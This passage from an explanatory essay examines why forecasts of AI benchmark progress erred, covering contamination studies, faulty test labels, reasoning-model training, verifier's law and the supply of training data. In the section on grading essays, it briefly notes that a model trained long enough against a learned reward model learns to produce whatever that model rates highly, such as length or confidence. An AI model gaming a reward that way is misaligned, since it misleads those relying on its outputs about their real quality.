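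Kocijan and colleagues conclude that solving the puzzles does not show common sense. Davis wrote another 60 schemas in 2015 but never published them. Testing on those would have helped to show how much of the 2019 score came from leaked sentences.

### New and altered school mathematics problems

The cleanest experiment with new questions concerns GSM8K, a set of school word problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and had to match the number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended solution, and the team discarded any problem whose answers disagreed. The team also matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, because models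 do worse with large numbers.

The comparison is fair only if the new problems are no harder, so the team checked this in several ways. Given four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. People in another group solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. Two language models that could not have seen GSM8K in training scored about the same on both sets.

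Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Phi and Mistral models did worse at almost every size. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to drop more (rank correlation about 0.6), which suggests they had partly memorised it. But the most advanced models dropped little or not at all, and even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems.

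*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested shortcuts more directly. It turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Some further versions added two clauses that affected the answer, and others added a clause that looked relevant but wasn't. In one problem with an irrelevant clause, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185 instead of 190.

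| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing names and numbers made almost no difference to GPT-4o's score. It lowered the small models' scores more, though the evidence is disputed. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the original 100 problems as exact. Their critics allow for chance in that score too, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are then not statistically significant. The other two changes had much larger effects. Phi-3.5-mini was only 7 points behind GPT-4o on the original problems but 43 points behind on problems with two more clauses, so the public score greatly overstated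 how close the small model was.

Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drops in accuracy from adding an irrelevant clause as evidence that the models match patterns rather than reason, which was a fair description of some of the mistakes. But o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost much less accuracy than GPT-4o, so the weakness was already shrinking. A forecaster who treated it as permanent would have expected too little progress.

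Forecasters usually predict the best score any system will get, so the small drops among the best models matter most. Even the largest drop on GSM1k, 8 points, would explain little of the MATH miss. If contamination had added that much to Minerva's score, the crowd's forecast would still have been about 30 points too low. Zhang and colleagues cite another team's results suggesting substantial contamination on MATH by 2024, even among the best models, but Google's checks on Minerva in 2022 found little sign of it. On MMLU, 8 points would account for most of the 10-point miss. GSM1k is weaker evidence about MMLU, though, because a model can answer a factual question from memory more easily than a math problem.

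### Label errors and faulty tests

Some of MMLU's official answers are also wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 100 questions in each of the 57 subjects. They found errors in more than 9% of this sample. They estimated a lower rate, 6.49%, for the whole benchmark because the worst subjects have fewer questions. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had errors, and many of these had the wrong answer marked as correct.

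These errors mostly lower scores. On virology, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on all the questions but 91% on those without errors. Label errors therefore cannot explain why MMLU scores were higher than forecasters expected, unless models had memorised the wrong answers. There was a hint of this in law and formal logic, where some models matched the official answers as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the answers, but a badly worded question can count as faulty even if its official answer is right.

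A more recent audit suggests that faulty questions can make forecasts too high. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to check whether a model's code solves each of 500 real programming problems. In the AI Digest survey of late 2024, the median forecast for the best score by the end of 2025 was 88%, but the actual best was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions were responsible, because other analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%.

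OpenAI's audit found a higher rate. Its staff examined 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark) that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to OpenAI's *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* ("Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding ability", 2026). That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 84%, so the survey's forecast was probably higher than a model could legitimately score.

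OpenAI also warned that solutions had entered models' training data, which would push scores up. Models seem able to pass even faulty tests. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, slightly more than the 84% that remain after removing the faulty ones. A model could pass a faulty test by luck or by remembering the published solution. Because contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, a rise from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months is weak evidence that models became better programmers.

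### Cybench and human difficulty

Forecasters in the same survey also predicted scores on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions in which the AI has to find and exploit weaknesses in computer programs. The record was 35% at the time, and the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, but the record reached 82%. The odds of solving a task rose 8.5-fold, while the median forecast implied a threefold rise. This was the forecasters' largest miss on a benchmark, though they were also 13 points too low on OSWorld, which tests everyday computer use.

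Epoch AI read the reasons given by a few dozen participants. Some had not extended the trend on Cybench or similar benchmarks, but had argued that the tasks were very hard without explaining how that led to a number. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. That mistake concerns what companies would publish, not the test or the technology. Epoch AI offers both reasons only as a guess. Contamination may also have contributed, because solutions to past competition tasks often appear online. Cybench is therefore only moderate evidence that forecasters misjudged a benchmark's difficulty.

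There is better evidence that people are bad at ranking tasks by how hard they are for AI. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to master Angry Birds decades before it could prove theorems publishable in top journals, which was too optimistic about the game and far too pessimistic about the theorems. When Steinhardt's group released the MATH benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

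How hard people find a task depends on human memory, attention and years of training, so it can be a poor guide to how hard the task is for AI. Few people can break into a computer program, but a language model is trained on a great deal of text about how to do it. People find multiplying long numbers tedious rather than difficult, but language models were unreliable at it for years. Human difficulty can still be useful for comparing tasks of the same kind. METR's time horizon, for instance, is based on how long tasks take people, but METR measured how AI performance varied with that time instead of assuming a relationship.

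### Open mathematical problems

Contamination is hardest to blame for an AI system's success on a problem nobody had solved, which is one reason Epoch AI built a benchmark of unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* notes that AI systems still struggled with high-school mathematics in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 they were solving problems meant to be solvable only by top experts. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) credited them with significant research of their own.

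Progress after that was very fast. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models. No proof had been published, so the models could not have copied one.

A model might still take a shortcut by searching for counterexamples, since one is enough to disprove a general claim. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, analysed the results on 372 open problems that OpenAI released in October and found that only 78 were counterexamples. Most of the rest proved or disproved general statements by argument. An average result took about three hours of ordinary computing on ChatGPT Pro, which they very roughly priced at $100 to $1,000.

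One of these results shows how badly experts can judge difficulty. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. OpenAI's model proved that no zeros lie in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. Mathematicians had previously ruled them out only in a narrowing sliver. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving this without proving the whole hypothesis. Yet according to the 199-page proof, its main contribution is making two existing methods work together. The problem may have seemed so far out of reach partly because no human had managed to combine them.

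A problem listed as open may already have been solved, though. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website listing the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years earlier. AI tools then helped reclassify about 100 more as solved. According to Scientific American, they helped mostly by searching the literature, although in many cases the models also combined known theorems into new or better solutions. A forgotten paper might well settle an obscure Erdős problem, but it is much less likely to settle one as famous as the Riemann hypothesis, which specialists follow closely.

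A list of solved problems also leaves out the failures. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model and published results on 372. It counted 63% of those as fully solved, or about 6% of the problems posed. The model's abilities in effect determined which problems made the list, so the results don't show that the typical open problem had become easy, though they do show that how hard people found a problem was a poor guide to whether the model would solve it.

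The flawed-test explanation therefore fails for mathematics in 2026. Some earlier scores may still have been unsound, since a model in 2022 could have relied on memory where its successors reason. But people who dismissed those scores as artefacts had little reason to expect that models would go on to prove theorems. The XPT superforecasters put the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold by July 2025 at 2.3%. This also looks more like an error about ability than about the test, because each year's contest has new problems.

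### Forecasting from the history of benchmarks

A forecaster can look up how quickly scores rose on earlier benchmarks instead of judging how hard a new one looks. The table below does this for Cybench, using five precedents that were available in late 2024. One of them, LAMBADA, tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Each precedent covers ten to twelve months, except LAMBADA, which covers the year after its release. The last column shows the score models would have reached on Cybench, starting from 35%, if the odds of success had grown by the same factor as in each precedent.

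| Precedent | Start | End | Growth in odds | Implied Cybench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2022–23 | 50.3% | 69.6% | 2.3-fold | 55% |
| MMLU, 2021–22 | 44% | 67.5% | 2.6-fold | 59% |
| MMLU, 2022–23 | 67.5% | 86.4% | 3.1-fold | 62% |
| LAMBADA, first year | 7.3% | 49% | 12-fold | 87% |
| MATH, 2021–22 | 6.9% | 50.3% | 14-fold | 88% |

The middle value is 62%, the same as the survey's median, so the participants' central forecast was reasonable on this evidence. But two of the five precedents imply a score above 82%, so a forecaster who used them would not have been surprised by the result. The same method would have helped in 2021, when applying LAMBADA's growth rate to MATH would have given a forecast of about 47%.

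Five well-known cases make a biased sample, because people remember the benchmarks that models solved. Scores on the Winograd challenge barely improved in its first seven years, and scores on adversarial CIFAR-10 rose less than forecasters expected. A proper list would include every benchmark released in a given period, including those that stalled or that researchers abandoned, and would give more weight to those most like the benchmark being forecast. Forecasters would use it mainly to set the range of their forecast.

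Forecasters should also predict two scores, one on the public benchmark and one on private questions of the same difficulty. If only the public score is higher than forecast, the benchmark has probably leaked. If both are higher, the forecaster underestimated the models. Keeping questions private takes planning. Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to AI companies' servers to test their models, so they kept back a few problems that they sent to nobody. They also promised to publish the rest by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%.

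*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) tested AI systems on ten research problems that had arisen in the contributors' own work. The contributors had human solutions for comparison, and referees reported on the AI systems' answers. Unlike open problems, these were known to be solvable, and unlike the problems in an ordinary benchmark, their solutions had not been published. But with only ten problems, each one moves the score by 10 percentage points, so a forecast for the next batch needs a wide range even if the forecaster knows exactly how able the systems are.

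## Training methods that forecasters did not foresee

AI systems have come to prove new theorems, which easy benchmarks cannot explain. They can do this partly because developers stopped relying on pretraining alone, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The scaling laws describe models trained only by pretraining. Since 2022, developers and users have added instruction tuning, step-by-step prompting and reinforcement learning on long written reasoning. A forecaster who did not allow for these additions made a method error, which better estimates of spending or compute would not have corrected.

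### How the methods work

A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may write an answer, but it may also write five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. OpenAI's InstructGPT, published in early 2022, dealt with this in three stages. People wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. People then compared several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score *r* that predicted their choices. The chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is modelled as

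*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

so equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means 88%. In the last stage the model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

ChatGPT, which used much the same method, reached several milestones years before the researchers in Grace's 2022 survey expected. OpenAI had published the method before the survey began, so secrecy does not explain why the researchers' forecasts were too late.

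Step-by-step prompting needs no extra training. The user shows the model a few worked solutions, or asks it to reason step by step, and the model writes out its working before the answer. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it does more computation when it writes a longer answer, and it can build on the intermediate results it has written down. The technique became well known in early 2022, a few months after the Hypermind crowd made its forecasts. The idea was older, but it did not help small models, as the MATH experiments with GPT-2 had shown.

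Reasoning models learn to do this well through reinforcement learning. The developer gives a model problems whose answers a computer can check, lets it write long attempts, and trains it to make the successful ones more likely. People don't have to write example reasoning for it to copy. Over many rounds, the model learns methods that raise its success rate, such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and announced o3 in December. DeepSeek published R1 and described its training in January 2025.

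### What the methods added

The Epoch Capabilities Index makes it possible to compare closely related models with and without reasoning training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They give each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and choose the values that best fit

score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

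A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models can therefore be compared even if they have taken different tests, provided that other models link those tests together. The published index rescales the capabilities so that GPT-5 scores 150. These pairs come from Epoch AI's figures:

| Model family | Ordinary version | Reasoning version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
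| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 135.8 | 136.2 | 0.4 |

DeepSeek released R1 less than a month after V3, the model it started from. Ordinary models were improving by 6 points a year, so the extra training produced a gain that would otherwise have taken about 13 months. Such training did not always help, and Google's early attempt with Gemini added almost nothing. A forecaster who knew that developers would train models to reason would still have had to guess how well it would work. These scores are now far below the best, as Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026.

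Instruction tuning has little measurable effect on this index. Vicuna, a version of Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, scored 93.9, compared with 99.9 for LLaMA itself, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Vicuna's training did not use human rankings, so this is only a rough guide to the effect of InstructGPT's method. Researchers can usually get a pretrained model to take a test by showing it a few example questions, but ordinary users want to ask their questions directly. Instruction tuning therefore helps explain why ChatGPT surprised people. It does not explain why forecasts for MATH and MMLU were too low, since Minerva and Chinchilla set their records in 2022 without it.

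### Paying for longer answers

Reasoning models also increased the benefit of using more inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers. Developers could already use it for repeated attempts, as Google did with Minerva. At the end of 2024, the highest-scoring AI model on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks, was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model. It made 128 attempts of 30 minutes at each task, and only the best one counted. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) gives its score as 0.61, at an estimated cost of $1,300. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 0.60 for about $600, with 16 attempts of two hours. The median human expert scored 0.66 in eight hours, at about $1,500.

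A record score therefore depends on how much someone was willing to spend, so a forecast needs to specify a budget or a number of attempts. For example, OpenAI announced that o3 scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but Binksmith and his colleagues did not count that score in their survey because they understood it to be the best of five attempts, and their rules allowed only one.

If most of the recent progress came from longer answers, further progress might soon become too expensive. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Wiblin recalls suggesting in January 2026 that longer answers might account for more than half of the gains of 2025. By July he was much less worried about cost. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had analysed METR's tasks and found that AI's successful work cost about 3% of what a human would charge, and that this share stayed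 about the same as the tasks got longer. Models do write hundreds or thousands of times more than they did several years ago, but mainly because people give them bigger tasks.

If an answer costs 3% as much as a person's work, a user can spend about 30 times more on it before the costs are equal. Wiblin expects this extra spending to allow one more jump in performance, possibly a small one, since returns diminish. Redwood's analysis covers a single set of tasks. It shows that longer answers had not made AI uneconomical, but not how much of the progress in 2025 came from them.

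### Forecasts made before and after o3

The AI Digest survey can help show how a new result changes forecasts, because it ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 people forecast before the announcement and 275 after it. Between the two groups' forecasts, the best reported score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%.

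Epoch AI describes the earlier group's median for the end of 2025 as about 30% below the actual result, 40.7%, and the later group's as about 10% too high. These must be percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues note that o3's 24% had already passed the earlier median. The medians were therefore roughly as follows:

| | Before o3 | After o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best reported score at the time | 2% | 24% |
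| Median forecast for the end of 2025 | about 11% | about 51% |
| Error (points) | −30 | +10 |
| Expected growth in the odds of success | 6-fold | 3.3-fold |

The later group's error was smaller and came mostly from its starting figure. That figure, 24%, was OpenAI's own measurement, but the question used Epoch AI's tests, on which o3 scored 18.7%. Applying the same 3.3-fold growth in odds to 18.7% would have given a forecast of about 43%, very close to the result.

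Forecasters who answered after the o3 announcement also did better over the whole survey. The ranks that AI Futures Project gives for its own staff imply that eight of the top 41 forecasters answered before o3, when about 14 would be expected if timing made no difference. But Cotra came third although she answered a week before the announcement, as she reported on Planned Obsolescence. Extra optimism also could not have helped much on SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast across all participants was already too high.

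Respondents chose when to answer, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. News of o3 may have attracted people who were already enthusiastic about AI. The later group also had up to seven more weeks of news, and the organisers updated some of the survey's reference figures partway through. Any of these could explain part of the difference in accuracy, but they are unlikely to explain a 40-point difference on the one benchmark where o3 had just raised the record twelvefold.

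The comparison is weaker evidence about unforeseen methods than it seems. By December 2024, o1-preview had been public for almost three months, so the earlier group could know that reasoning models existed and that o1-preview had scored only 1% on FrontierMath. They lacked evidence of how far the same approach would go with more training. Their error was mainly in converting what they knew about the method into a forecast of scores. An unforeseen method better explains the miss by participants in the XPT, who forecast Olympiad gold in 2022, because the systems that won it were reasoning models and the first of those was still two years away.

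### Whether trends already include inventions

Developers regularly invent new methods, and any long trend in AI performance includes the effects of past ones. A forecaster who extends the trend is therefore assuming more inventions, even without knowing what they will be. If new methods keep arriving at a steady rate, performance should stay on the trend even when nobody foresaw a particular method.

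METR's time horizons support this view for the earlier methods. They doubled about every seven months from 2019, and neither instruction tuning nor step-by-step prompting obviously changed that rate. Ho and colleagues likewise fitted a single straight line to the best models' capabilities, which rose by 0.55 units a year on their original scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). They also found that a trend fitted in September 2024, when o1-preview appeared, would have only slightly underestimated later progress.

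Epoch AI found stronger evidence of a real surprise in reasoning models. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and tested each on the following months. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. In June 2024 the record on the capabilities index was 130. At the ordinary models' rate of 6 points a year, it would have reached about 142 by June 2026, 20 points below the actual record.

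These findings conflict less than they appear to, because whether reasoning models exceeded the trend depends on where the trend begins. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024, a rise of 0.17 a year. GPT-5 then reached 2.65 in August 2025, a rise of 0.74 a year. A forecaster who extrapolated from the trend since GPT-4 would have badly underestimated reasoning models. Including the faster progress before GPT-4 would have made the forecast much closer.

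It is also uncertain whether reasoning models caused the change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in METR's trend to October 2024, but an estimate posted in the discussion of *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates it to late April, with little chance that it came after mid-May.

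However, an early estimated date for the acceleration does not rule out reasoning models as its cause. If the analyst requires the old and new trend lines to meet, a sudden jump puts their meeting point earlier than the jump itself. With slopes of 6 and 14 points a year, a jump of just over 3 points in September would move the meeting point back to April. A harder problem is that developers started using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning in the same few months, so analysts cannot separate their effects with these data.

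### Why the supply of inventions matters

Even a smooth trend can depend on inventions continuing. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, suppose that each technology follows an S-curve and that overall ability is the product of the separate technologies. With *k* technologies whose midpoints are *α* apart, ability at time *x* is

*f*(*x*) = *σ*(*x* − *α*) × *σ*(*x* − 2*α*) × … × *σ*(*x* − *kα*)

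where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). Well before its midpoint, each factor grows exponentially, and well after it, the factor hardly changes. With three technologies, the growth rate starts at 3, falls to about 2 after the first midpoint and 1 after the second, and then approaches zero. Growth stays exponential at a constant rate only if a new technology arrives each time an old one levels off.

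Applying this idea to METR's data, Ge and colleagues estimated that improvement in base models passed its midpoint in November 2024 and that improvement in reasoning would do so in June 2026. They also fitted a single S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025, but that curve has already proved wrong. An S-curve levels off at twice its midpoint height, and the best time horizon in mid-2025 was about two hours, so this curve's limit would be about four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 passed that in November 2025, and later models have gone far beyond it.

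The two-technology version is harder to test. METR's time horizon was still growing rapidly in November 2026, but Ge and colleagues could attribute this to a newer invention. They offered their curves as evidence that exponential forecasts are fragile, rather than as forecasts, and the theory does show how such forecasts could fail. But it can't be used to predict a slowdown unless someone specifies in advance what counts as a new technology.

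### Counting breaks in the trend

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that few inventions have changed the course of progress. He counts only two breaks in the history of AI. The computation used in the largest training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and time horizons began to grow faster around 2024. Cotra's report already accounted for the first break.

The count depends on the measures used. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems judge research experiments compared with human experts, reports another break in December 2025, when GPT-5.2 appeared, after which the main measure doubled every 2.3 to 4.8 months. The test covers one narrow skill, and the analysis searched across release dates for the most pronounced break, which makes it easier to find one by chance. But programmers also reported a sudden improvement in coding agents that month, which Wiblin attributes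 to Claude Opus 4.5. He knows of no new method that explains it, only more training of the kind developers were already doing.

A jump in the rate of progress can also be temporary. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, the company's own version of the capabilities index rose by six months' worth of progress in three months. Over the next two months, progress returned to about the old rate. Wiblin attributes the jump to Anthropic having trained an unusually large model earlier than the trend would have suggested. So a break in the trend, or the lack of one, may not show whether anything new was invented.

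Alexander's case for treating progress as predictable also relies on measuring it in effective compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects that this measure does not work for training on human feedback, long reasoning, or the use of images and tools. If no amount of extra pretraining would make a model reliably follow instructions, nobody can express the benefit of instruction tuning as a saving in training compute.

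Researchers can often calculate how much training compute a method saves on a particular test, but the saving can differ greatly between subjects, as Davidson and colleagues found for Minerva. A model like Cotra's, which uses one rate for all algorithmic progress, cannot represent such a method well. Her kind of trend could not capture the surprising effect of instruction tuning on usefulness. Reasoning models fit the trend better, though they also made it steeper on most measures.

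### Leaving room for the next method

A forecaster can reserve some probability for improvements nobody has named yet. If they arrive at random at a steady rate of *λ* a year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − *e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>. The rate depends heavily on what one counts:

| What to count | Rate | Within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks in trend: two from 2010 to 2025 | 0.125 a year | 12% | 31% |
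| Major new methods: three from 2020 to 2025 | 0.5 a year | 39% | 78% |

Neither count is based on a systematic history. The count of methods includes only those described in this section, all of which succeeded, and Alexander identified his breaks by looking at charts. The rate may not be steady either. Yudkowsky expected people to search harder for new methods if existing ones looked too slow, which would make inventions more likely when a trend began to flatten.

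The right rate also depends on what the forecast already includes. Someone who predicts scores from scaling laws for plain pretraining should use the higher rate, because those laws leave out later methods. Someone who extends a trend that already includes such methods should add only the chance of a break in the trend, because the higher rate would count the methods twice.

For example, the record on the capabilities index was 162.5 in June 2026, and 14 points a year would take it to 176.5 in June 2027. If a break halfway through the year added 6 points at once and doubled the rate after that, the record would reach 189.5. Giving this a 12% chance raises the average forecast by less than 2 points and hardly moves the median, but it makes a score near 190 a serious possibility. The forecaster should also allow for inventions running out, since the record would reach only 168.5 if progress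 fell back to 6 points a year.

Forecasts of a single benchmark need wider margins of error than forecasts of an average across many, because averaging smooths out jumps. Survey respondents who answered before o3 was announced expected the odds of solving a FrontierMath problem to grow about sixfold by the end of 2025. By OpenAI's figures, o3 had already raised those odds about 15-fold by the end of 2024.

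## Training data and automatically checkable rewards

Reinforcement learning gave reasoning models much of their advantage, but it works efficiently only where a computer can check answers. AI may therefore have progressed fastest on tasks with plenty of existing human-written examples or automatically checkable answers, while forecasters judged tasks' difficulty by their intellectual prestige. The researchers surveyed in 2016, for instance, expected machines to fold laundry decades before they succeeded in the Putnam mathematics competition. If this explanation is right, forecasters made an input error about data and a conversion error about how much ability training would produce on each task.

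### Training on checked answers

Pretraining is a form of imitation, as Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, because it pushes a model towards reproducing the patterns in human writing. In *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, the model practises instead. One common version works like this for a mathematics problem whose answer is 42:

1. The model writes eight attempts, choosing its words partly at random so that the attempts differ.
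2. A program compares each final answer with 42 and awards 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the average award from each attempt's own. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. The training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the words of the right attempts slightly more likely and those of the wrong attempts slightly less likely.

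The developer repeats this over a large collection of problems. For programming problems, the checker runs unit tests on each attempt to see whether the code gives the right output for a given input.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. When each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 1%, that chance is 8% with eight attempts and 47% with 64. A model therefore needs some competence before training on checkable answers can improve it, and it usually gets that competence from human examples during pretraining.

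Essays are harder to grade than tasks with answers a computer can check. A thousand computers that each run one test a second could grade a million attempts in about 17 minutes, whereas people who spent ten minutes on each of a million essays would need more than 80 working years and would often disagree. Developers can train a second model to predict people's ratings, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, but a model trained on those predictions for long enough learns to produce whatever the second model rates highly, which may be length or confidence. Business plans are even harder to grade because their results take years to arrive and depend partly on luck, and nobody can reset the market for another attempt. According to *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026), the cost of evaluation prevents developers from training as heavily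 on such tasks, which include much work in healthcare and business, as on automatically checkable ones.

### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 study of emergent abilities, turned this idea into a general rule in July 2025. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, he argued that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. A task is verifiable to the extent that people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's real quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of only passing or failing.

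The conditions do not always follow the boundaries between subjects. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, while testing a new diet takes years even though proposing one takes seconds. An answer key or a good set of tests, prepared in advance, makes a hard problem easy to mark. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) finds similar differences within research. A computer can check a formal proof, but only experts can judge whether a result is new or where a physicist's approximation stops being valid.

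A developer with an answer key can mark MMLU instantly, but a model taking the test has no comparable way to catch its own mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that language models gain more from checking answers to mathematics problems and Sudoku than from checking factual recall, where verifying an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it.

As a forecasting rule, the law has serious gaps. Wei gives no scale for "proportional" and no timetable beyond "the next few years", and a defender can always say that an unsolved task was impossible. His main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks, nearly all of which meet the first four conditions. But he also says that tests failing those conditions would be unlikely to become popular, so benchmarks contain almost no uncheckable tasks for comparison. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* calls this searching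 under the streetlight.

### The supply of text

Some people underestimated how much models could achieve through practice, and others expected models to run out of text to learn from. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) estimated that there were about 9 trillion words of high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and filtered web pages. The largest training sets held about 2 trillion words and were doubling in size every 16 months. At that rate they would reach 9 trillion words in just under three years.

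In 2024, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* raised the team's estimate of the usable supply to about 300 trillion tokens, or 240 trillion words. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be better for training than curated collections, and that models could train on the same text several times with little harm. The estimated supply rose almost 30-fold, but the expected date of exhaustion moved only about four years later, to 2028 (80% interval 2026 to 2032), because data use was growing exponentially. By then, Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 12 trillion words, more than the 2022 central estimate of the entire high-quality supply.

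The first paper appeared just after the XPT closed, so it cannot have caused the XPT's low forecasts. But anyone who used the paper to predict a plateau would have made an input error, because developers had several ways to get more data.

One way to get more training text was to pay people to write it. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing all day could produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. That is too expensive for general pretraining, but a specialised collection can be much smaller, as Minerva's was. At the same speed, about 140 people could write a billion words in a year.

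Models can also write training data. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024. But models trained repeatedly on unfiltered model output produce increasingly uniform and unrealistic text. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, a commentary on the AI Index report, says that synthetic text has not fully replaced human text in pretraining. Synthetic text works better in mathematics and programming, where developers can check solutions and discard the wrong ones.

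Reinforcement learning needs even less human writing, because it requires only a problem and a way to check the answer. The model's own attempts become the training data, and one problem can yield thousands of them. Developers then lack good problems with reliable checks, which are themselves difficult to verify.

### Whether the explanation fits the misses

The table below rates some forecast targets by amount of training data and ease of checking. "Plentiful" means the web contains a lot of relevant human work.

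| Target | Human examples | Cheap automatic check | Result compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | plentiful | yes | 38 points higher |
| MMLU, June 2022 | plentiful | yes | 10 points higher |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | plentiful | yes | 20 points higher |
| Olympiad gold | plentiful | partly | early |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | plentiful | yes | 7 points lower |
| History essay, 2016 survey | plentiful | no | about on time |
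| Adversarial CIFAR-10, June 2022 | limited | yes | 4 points lower |
| Angry Birds, 2016 survey | limited | yes | late |
| Folding laundry, 2016 survey | limited | no | late |

The availability of training data fits the pattern of forecasting errors better than automatic checking does. Every large underestimate involved plentiful human examples, while AI fell short of the forecast on three of the targets that a machine could check easily, two of which had few human examples. One of the three, Angry Birds, meets all of Wei's conditions, since a computer can restart the game at will and read off the score, though developers may not have tried very hard at it. Wei's law also cannot explain the forecasting errors on MATH and MMLU in 2022, because neither Minerva nor Chinchilla used reinforcement learning on checked answers. It is more relevant to Cybench and the Olympiad, although the Olympiad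 systems wrote proofs in ordinary language, which a program cannot mark as easily as a final number.

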